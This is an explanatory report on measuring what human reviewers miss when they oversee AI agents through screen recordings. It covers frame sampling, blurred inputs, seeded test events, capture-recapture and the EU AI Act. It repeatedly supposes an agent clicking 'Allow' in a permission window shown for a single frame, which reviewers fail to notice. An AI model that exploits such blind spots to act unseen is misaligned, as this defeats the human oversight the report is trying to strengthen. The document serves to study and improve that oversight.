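If frame 137 is among the sampled frames, the reviewer can look at the permission window for as long as she wants. If it isn't, she knows that the model never received it. An hour of video sampled once a second becomes 3,600 pictures. At one second each, they take an hour to check, whereas checking every frame of the video would take 30 hours.

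The size of the pictures matters too. If the reviewer can't read "Share contacts" in the shrunken picture, she has some reason to doubt that the model could, although models can use patterns that people don't perceive.

No experiment described here isolates the benefit of a restricted input. The nearest evidence is the capsule endoscopy experiment, in which experts found far more lesions in selected stills than in the full video. But the software had chosen those stills because they looked suspicious, whereas ordinary frame sampling takes images at fixed time intervals.

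A reviewer who sees only the frames the model saw also misses whatever the sampling skipped. That may include a half-second warning that she would probably have noticed in the recording at normal speed, so the saved frames should supplement the recording instead of replacing it. The method also does little for faint features, which she can't see however long she looks. And when a model chooses its own frames, its log may not record which ones it loaded, so the developer has to capture them separately.

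### Blurring the model's input

A developer can also degrade the video before the model receives it, so that the model, like the reviewer, misses brief and faint features. One possible starting point is a filter that ITU suggests television sets could use for a small number of highly sensitive viewers. It would reduce changes at 10 hertz and above by 20 decibels or more, to a tenth of their strength or less, but it would also blur the picture.

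Blurring weakens a brief feature but doesn't delete it. Suppose the developer replaces each frame with the average of itself and its two neighbours. A window of brightness 100 on a background of 40 becomes a window of brightness 60 that lasts three frames, which a model can still detect easily. A faint window of brightness 46 becomes one of 42, which a person would probably miss, but software can easily find a difference of two levels in a screen recording.

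To remove it, the developer has to discard information, for example by rounding brightness to the nearest multiple of 5, which turns 42 back into 40. Even this may fail in camera footage. Random noise pushes some pixels past a rounding threshold and not others, so the average of thousands of rounded pixels can still rise and fall with a person's pulse.

For fine detail, the developer can shrink the picture to imitate a more distant viewer. Hammou and colleagues did this to adapt programs that ignore viewing distance. They multiplied the picture's size by

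60 ÷ (pixels per degree of the viewer's visual field).

At 2.2 metres from the screen, a viewer had 120 pixels per degree of visual angle, so the researchers halved the picture. This significantly improved most of the programs' predictions of what people saw. However, the researchers describe the method as an approximation for medium and fine detail and don't expect it to work reliably when the resizing formula requires enlargement. The formula usually requires enlargement at a desk. A reviewer 60 centimetres from a full-HD monitor 30 centimetres tall has about 38 pixels per degree, so the picture would be enlarged by more than half.

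The larger problem is that the model loses signals it could have used. If the blur works, the monitor no longer detects the permission window and agrees with the reviewer only because both miss it, which defeats the purpose of a monitor. Blurring is more reasonable for a model whose answers must rest on visible evidence, such as one that drafts a description for a court. Blurring an agent's input also doesn't restrict its actions, so it can still click "Allow" in a window that nobody sees.

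### Training models to ignore small changes

Robust training leaves the input alone and changes what the model learns from it. Ordinary training looks for settings θ that make the average error small. Robust training, in its standard form, minimises the error after the worst small alteration δ to each picture x with label y:

minimise over θ: E[max over δ of error(θ, x + δ, y)], with no pixel changed by more than ε.

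During training, software repeatedly searches for the change to a picture that most misleads the model, and the model then learns from the changed picture. These changes make non-robust features useless, so the model has to rely on features that survive them, such as the shape of an ear.

Training classifiers to resist malicious alterations makes them less accurate on ordinary pictures. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Madry, Makelov and colleagues trained classifiers on small photographs in ten classes. Robust training raised accuracy on altered pictures from 3.5% to 45.8%, but lowered it on ordinary pictures from 95.2% to 87.3%. In 2024, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached 74% on altered pictures from the same collection, while the best ordinary classifiers were close to 100% on unaltered ones. They also found that some of the permitted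 alterations confuse people, so a limit on pixel changes only roughly approximates what people can see.

Robust training covers only the alterations its designer specifies. Training against changes of a few brightness levels per pixel does not cover the permission window, which changes its pixels by 60 levels and is invisible only because it is brief. A developer could also train the model to give the same answer under another kind of alteration, such as replacing any one frame with its neighbour. The model would then not depend on any single frame, but a monitor trained this way would learn to ignore the event it should report.

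Nor is it clear that robust training would remove signals such as race in medical images, which don't depend on one fragile texture.

### Aligning models with human vision

Another line of research tries to make models represent pictures more as people do. It helps to know first how much models and people differ. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human…*, gave 45 image models the faint striped patterns that vision scientists use on people. They checked whether each model's internal response to a pattern began to differ from its response to a plain grey field where people begin to see the stripes.

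None of the models Cai and colleagues tested followed the human sensitivity curve. DINOv2, a widely used image model, came closest overall, and models resembled people most in how a strong pattern hides a weak one. Models tended to respond less than people to low contrast. This is compatible with their ability to use faint features, because the tests measured the size of the overall response, and a later stage of a model can use a very small one. The tests used only still images, so the results don't cover brief features.

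Researchers often use an odd-one-out task to bring models' judgments closer to people's. People see three pictures and choose the one that fits least well with the other two, and training then adjusts a model until it makes similar choices. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), which *Nature* published in 2025, did this with a method called AligNet. The gains were largest for broad distinctions. On one set of triplets, individual people matched the majority's choice 89% of the time, and the adjusted models matched it more often.

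This kind of alignment need not reduce accuracy. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) reviews several methods. Crude adjustments make models worse at other tasks, but a method that preserves the finer structure of a model's representations keeps performance steady or improves it slightly. Models aligned by another method were better at counting objects and finding matching pictures. More recent approaches include training models on very broad categories, in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026), and making them sensitive to context, in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026).

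Alignment training reduces performance only slightly because it doesn't require the model to give up much. People pick the odd one out of three pictures using only what they see, so their answers teach the model nothing about what to do with features they don't see. A model could group X-rays exactly as radiologists do and still carry information about race in a part of its representation that the task never tests. Alignment may make a model's mistakes easier for people to understand, but it is weak evidence that the model has stopped using features people can't see.

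### Comparing full and restricted inputs

A developer who doesn't want to lose useful signals can run the same model on the full recording and the blurred version. If the model reports a permission window only when given the full recording, its answer probably depends on something the reviewer would miss at normal speed. The developer can send that recording for frame-stepping or measurement, and leave recordings with matching answers to ordinary review.

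The comparison requires at least one extra run of the model, and its result will sometimes be misleading. Blur can make ordinary text illegible to the model, which changes the answer for a reason unrelated to the reviewer's limits. Models can also give different answers to the same input, so the developer should first run the model several times on the full recording to measure how often that happens. Matching answers don't prove that the model used only evidence the reviewer could see, because a signal too faint for the reviewer to notice may survive the blur. The comparison is most informative when the restricted version removes only one suspected feature, as in a copy of the recording without frame 137.

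## How can an organisation measure what its reviewers miss?

People will still judge many recordings by eye, however much a company measures with software. Suppose its reviewers watch 10,000 ten-second recordings of AI agents, report violations in 100 and approve the other 9,900. The company can check the 100 reports, but it doesn't know how many violations were approved, so it can't calculate its reviewers' sensitivity, the share of all violations they catch. To estimate it, the company can add recordings of known violations to the queue, have reviewers judge the same recordings separately and compare their reports, or inspect some approved recordings much more slowly.

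### Why agreement is not enough

It is easier to have two reviewers judge the same recordings and count how often they agree, but this doesn't measure what both of them miss. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recordings contain a permission window that appears for only one frame, and neither reviewer sees any of the windows. The reviewers agree on all 1,000 recordings, even though their sensitivity to these windows is zero.

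Two experts can also miss the same thing, even when it is visible. In *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024) studied 729 breast cancers from an Australian screening programme. In every case, two radiologists had independently reported an earlier scan as normal. Other experts re-examined those earlier scans alongside the later scans and laboratory reports, and judged that about a quarter of the cancers had been visible but missed. Hindsight probably made those cancers easier to find. The study included only cancers that the programme later detected, so a quarter is not the programme's overall miss rate.

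Two AI models detected 83% and 80% of the missed cancers, compared with 90% and 87% of the others. A model could therefore catch many cancers that two people overlook, but cases that are hard for people also tend to be harder for models.

Comparing each reviewer with the average has a similar weakness. *Ensuring radiology reporting quality across a national lung cancer screening program* (Babar, Selby and colleagues, 2026) describes the checks at HLH, a company that reports about 85% of lung screening scans for the health service in England. HLH calculates how often each radiologist refers patients for further assessment. A proposed minimum referral rate of 1% for lung nodules would have flagged one of 136 radiologists as possibly missing nodules. Babar and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume the average is about right because they don't know the right answers. If all 136 radiologists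 missed the same kind of nodule, the comparison would not detect it.

### Planting known events

A seeded test item is a known event that a company places in the review queue to measure how often reviewers detect it. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Real threats are so rare that screeners would get almost no feedback without the inserted images (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). The images also make targets more common, which counteracts people's tendency to miss rare ones. At many airports, EU rules require screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

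Screeners at the airport in the study caught 88% of the inserted threats, and earlier studies reported 80 to 90%. Riz à Porta and colleagues think the system could also improve detection, but they infer this from research on feedback and motivation.

Suppose a company's reviewers catch all of 300 seeded events. If they really miss a share q of such events, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − q)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which that chance falls to 5%:

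(1 − q)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so q ≈ 1%.

In general, after n catches and no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/n. If one recording in 50 is seeded and a reviewer watches 200 a day, she gets four seeded events a day and needs 75 working days to reach 300. Ten reviewers together would reach 300 in eight days, but each would have had only about 30. A reviewer could catch all 30 and still have a miss rate of almost 10%, so the pooled result could hide one weak reviewer.

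The bound applies only to events like the seeded ones. If every seeded permission window stays on screen for two seconds, a perfect score is no evidence that reviewers would notice a window that lasts one frame. The company should seed windows of different lengths, positions and contrasts, and report results for each kind separately. Riz à Porta and colleagues calculated a separate miss rate for each stored threat, which appeared an average of 376 times over a year.

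The bound also holds only at the seeded frequency. Reviewers who see one violation in every 50 recordings will probably search more carefully than reviewers who see one in every 1,000. While the seeding continues, that extra care also helps reviewers catch real violations in the same queue. If the company seeds its queue for one month a year, the result applies only to that month.

Unrealistic items can distort the measurement too. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images from the airport's system. The ratings suggest that 34% of the inserted threats had a visible flaw, such as a badly aligned object, or showed an implausible scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of threats inserted among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those inserted into bags. If screeners caught every unrealistic threat, an overall hit rate of 88% would mean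 they caught only (88 − 34) / 66 = 82% of the realistic ones.

A permission window pasted into a compressed recording might likewise have sharper edges than everything around it. The company can avoid this by having a test agent click "Allow" in a real window while the usual software records the screen. It must also remove seeded recordings before it counts incidents or trains a model on the reviewers' judgements.

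A separate test with known answers is easier to run than seeding. Babar and colleagues report that radiologists' scores on a British set of test mammograms are a useful guide to how well they perform in real screening, and are especially useful for identifying weak readers. Nobody has yet confirmed this for lung screening.

### Estimating the total from two reviews

Capture-recapture estimates how many events two reviewers both missed from how often they found the same ones. Suppose reviewer A finds 80 violations, reviewer B finds 70, and 60 are on both lists. Together they have found 80 + 70 − 60 = 90. B found 60 of A's 80, or 75%. If B also finds 75% of all violations, her 70 are 75% of the total:

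estimated total = 80 × 70 / 60 ≈ 93.

The two reviewers have therefore probably missed about three violations between them. Chance alone could put the total anywhere from 90 to about 98.

Biologists use the same reasoning when two people count animals from the same side of an aircraft. In one set of surveys that *Errors in aerial survey count data* analyses, one observer did not record about 36% of the other's sightings.

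The estimate requires the reviewers to work independently. If they talk, or if both see the same model's flags, their lists will overlap more and the estimated total will be too low. False alarms can make it too high. If ten of A's 80 reports are wrong and B makes none of the same mistakes, the correct calculation is 70 × 70 / 60 ≈ 82, so the original estimate was 11 too high. Someone has to check the reports for false alarms before using the formula.

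Even with independent reviewers, the estimate will be too low if some violations are much harder to notice than others. Suppose there are 100 easy violations, of which each reviewer finds 90%, and 100 hard ones, of which each finds 20%. On average, each reviewer finds 110 violations, and 85 of these (81 easy and 4 hard) are found by both. The estimate is therefore 110 × 110 / 85 ≈ 142, although the true total is 200. *Effects of distance on detectability of Arctic waterfowl using double‐observer sampling* describes this as a known bias but reports that correcting for the birds' distance from the helicopter hardly changed its estimates.

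The method fails completely for events that neither reviewer can see. Suppose the recordings also contain 50 one-frame windows, which both reviewers miss. The reviewers' lists stay the same, so the estimate is still 93 although the total is 143. The company would conclude that the pair had found 96% of the violations, but they had found only 63%.

Researchers who count marine animals face the same problem and divide it into two biases. Perception bias occurs when an observer overlooks an animal at the surface, and availability bias occurs when the animal is underwater as the plane passes. *Co-Occurrence and Habitat Use of Fin Whales, Striped Dolphins* explains that availability depends on how long animals stay at the surface and how fast the aircraft flies. In video review, the corresponding factors are an event's duration and the review speed. A second observer helps measure only perception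 bias. For example, the two-observer calculation in *Drone images afford more detections of marine wildlife than real-time observers* gives the chance that at least one observer sees a group of dugongs, provided the group is available to be seen.

To correct for availability, researchers need information that doesn't come from observers. *The Devil We Don't Know*, a survey of giant devil rays in the Mediterranean, used data from electronic tags on three rays. The tagged rays spent about 49% of daylight hours in the top ten metres of water, where people in a plane can see them. An estimate of 100 visible rays would therefore imply a total of about 204, though three animals are a weak basis for the correction. In video review, frame differencing or slow inspection can serve the same purpose as the tags.

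### What a second reader adds in medicine

Breast screening provides the largest test of double reading. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, studied 99,013 Dutch screening examinations in which neither radiologist knew the other's opinion. The first readers found 616 cancers, and the second readers found 82 more, an increase of 13%. False alarms rose from 2,312 to 2,842, so for each extra cancer found, about six or seven more healthy women were recalled unnecessarily.

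Another 162 cancers were found before the women's next screening, so the whole programme's sensitivity was 81%. These cancers can show what both readers missed, though some may not have been visible at the time. In a lung screening trial that Babar and colleagues cite, half of the cancers found between screenings had been visible on the earlier scan and 35% had not.

Coolen and colleagues also warn that radiologists may read differently when they know a colleague will look too. The first readers might have found more than 616 cancers if they had worked alone. If so, the second readers added less than it appeared.

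Other studies of second readers report varying results. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, double reading with a discussion of disagreements raised average sensitivity from 63.9% to 68.6%. In the discussion, the readers dismissed one cancer that the first reader had considered suspicious, and it surfaced later. *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers* reports a larger gain when radiologists read lung scans with the help of a radiographer's findings. Average sensitivity rose from 77.5% to 90.8%, although one of the four radiologists did not improve, and false alarms rose from 0.33 to 0.60 per scan. Geijer and Geijer (2018), in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology,a systematic review*, found that second readers disagreed with the original report in 0.4 to 22% of cases across 46 studies. They conclude that hospitals must weigh the benefit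 against the cost.

Additional readers don't have to be experts. In *Sensitivity and inter-observer variability for capsule endoscopy image analysis*, Chen, Enayati and colleagues (2006) gave ten medical students a half-hour introduction to the software and ten capsule recordings that contained ten known lesions. The students found 80% of the lesions on average. At least five students found each lesion, so the group missed none. But ten lesions is a small sample, and by the calculation used for seeded events, the group's true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. The students also marked many things that were not among the ten lesions, and a doctor would have to review all their marks. According to *Small-Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, European guidance similarly accepts qualified nurses and trained technicians as first readers but leaves the diagnosis to the doctor.

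A panel works best for events that each person has some chance of noticing. If each reviewer has a 20% chance, independent of the others, ten reviewers have an 89% chance of at least one detection. Adding reviewers doesn't help if none of them can notice the event. Larger panels also produce more false alarms. If each reviewer independently reports 5% of clean recordings by mistake, about 40% of clean recordings will get at least one false report from a panel of ten.

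### Slow inspection of a random sample

The most direct way to find what fast review misses is to inspect a random sample of approved recordings frame by frame. Suppose inspectors check about 500 recordings, 5% of the 9,900 approved from the company's queue of 10,000, and find five violations.

An error rate of 1% among the 9,900 approvals means 99 missed violations, almost as many as the 100 that reviewers found, so their sensitivity is only about 50%. This estimate is imprecise because the sample is small for such rare events. Five violations in 500 recordings are consistent with about 30 to 230 misses in the whole queue, or a sensitivity between about 30% and 76%. Even if the inspectors found no violations, the upper bound would be 3/500 of the approvals, or 59 misses, and sensitivity could still be as low as 63%.

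Reviewing all 10,000 recordings at double speed takes about 14 hours, while inspecting 500 of them at one second per frame takes about 42 hours. Skipping unchanged frames can cut the inspection time sharply. The company could also inspect a larger share of recordings from agents that handle money or personal data, but it would then have to weight the results so that those recordings don't count too heavily in the overall estimate.

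HLH rechecks 5% of the lung scans that its radiologists report as negative, using software to spread the sample across hospitals and radiologists. It follows the example of a trial in Yorkshire, in which reviewers judged 1% of randomly chosen negative scans unsatisfactory. However, the second reader sees the original report, and only the cases she criticises go to a panel that doesn't know her opinion. If the report leads her to overlook a nodule that the first radiologist missed, the audit records the scan as satisfactory. A company can avoid this by hiding the reviewer's verdict from the inspector and including some recordings that the reviewer rejected, so that the inspector can't assume the reviewer approved them all.

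The slow inspection also makes errors, which seeding the audit sample can help to measure. If inspectors find 45 of 50 seeded one-frame windows, they catch about 90% of that kind. Finding five real ones would then suggest that the sample contained five or six.

To measure what reviewers miss in practice, an organisation should score their first answers, before any discussion. When Piccirelli and colleagues compared a fast reading mode with full reading of capsule videos, the fast mode's sensitivity for individual lesions was 80% before a consensus review and 98% after it. Discussion can correct mistakes in the reference, but it can also lead people to revise answers they would have acted on in ordinary work.

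### What the records must contain

A log entry such as "reviewed and approved" is too vague for any of these methods. *Artificial intelligence to improve polyp detection and screening time* describes widely used capsule software that lets readers change the playback speed or switch to a mode that shows only selected frames, so two people who "read the video" may have seen different frames or watched at different speeds.

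| Record | Why the company needs it |
|---|---|
| Hash and frame rate of the file | To confirm that reviewer, inspector and model used the same recording |
| Playback speed and every change to it | To calculate how long an event lasted for the reviewer |
| Screen refresh rate and the frames actually drawn | To establish whether the event appeared on her screen at all |
| Pauses, replays and frame-stepping | To find moments when she had extra time to look |
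| Picture size and zoom | To judge whether she could have read small text |
| Flags on screen and when they appeared | To tell independent findings from prompted ones |
| First answer, later changes and their times | To score her judgement before any discussion |

With these records, a company can look for the cause of each miss. Suppose two reviewers miss the same 200-millisecond permission window. One watched at four times normal speed, so the window was on screen for 50 milliseconds and the player may have skipped some of its frames. The other watched at normal speed and the player showed her every frame, so her miss was more likely a lapse of attention. Without the records, the misses look identical, and the company might send both reviewers for training when one of them only needed to slow the playback.

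### The EU's human oversight requirement

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems but doesn't require anyone to measure what the overseers miss. Under *Article 14*, the developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The system must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

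The rule doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed on July 8, 2026, amended the Act. The high-risk rules now take effect on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Most of the technical standards that would help companies comply are still unfinished.

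High-risk uses include scoring exams, sorting job applications and controlling critical infrastructure, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. An agent that books flights on someone's computer wouldn't normally count as high-risk. Article 14 concerns systems in use, so it doesn't cover the reviewers whose judgements train a model.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires companies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the system's automatic logs, which record what the AI system did, for at least six months. Neither article specifies a maximum review speed or a minimum sensitivity, requires a record of which frames a reviewer saw, or mentions seeded tests.

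The Act requires a second person only when a system identifies someone remotely, for example from a camera image of their face. Two competent people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities. The rule protects people from false matches, but it doesn't help find matches the system missed, because the two people check only the matches it reports.

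A company could therefore appoint trained reviewers, give them a stop button, warn them about automation bias and keep every required log without knowing whether the reviewers catch 90% of violations or 10%. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on developers neglects how design and working conditions cause automation bias. It also discusses how hard it would be to enforce a duty to make people aware of the bias. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies often offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends recording who the reviewer is, what authority she has, what should make her intervene and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. These records would be better evidence, but they would still omit any abnormal behaviour the reviewer didn't notice.

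There is still a good argument under the Act for measuring sensitivity. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a regulator could reasonably ask how a company knows that they do. Results from seeded tests and slow inspections would be much stronger evidence than a training certificate. No court or finished standard has yet settled whether the law requires such measurement.
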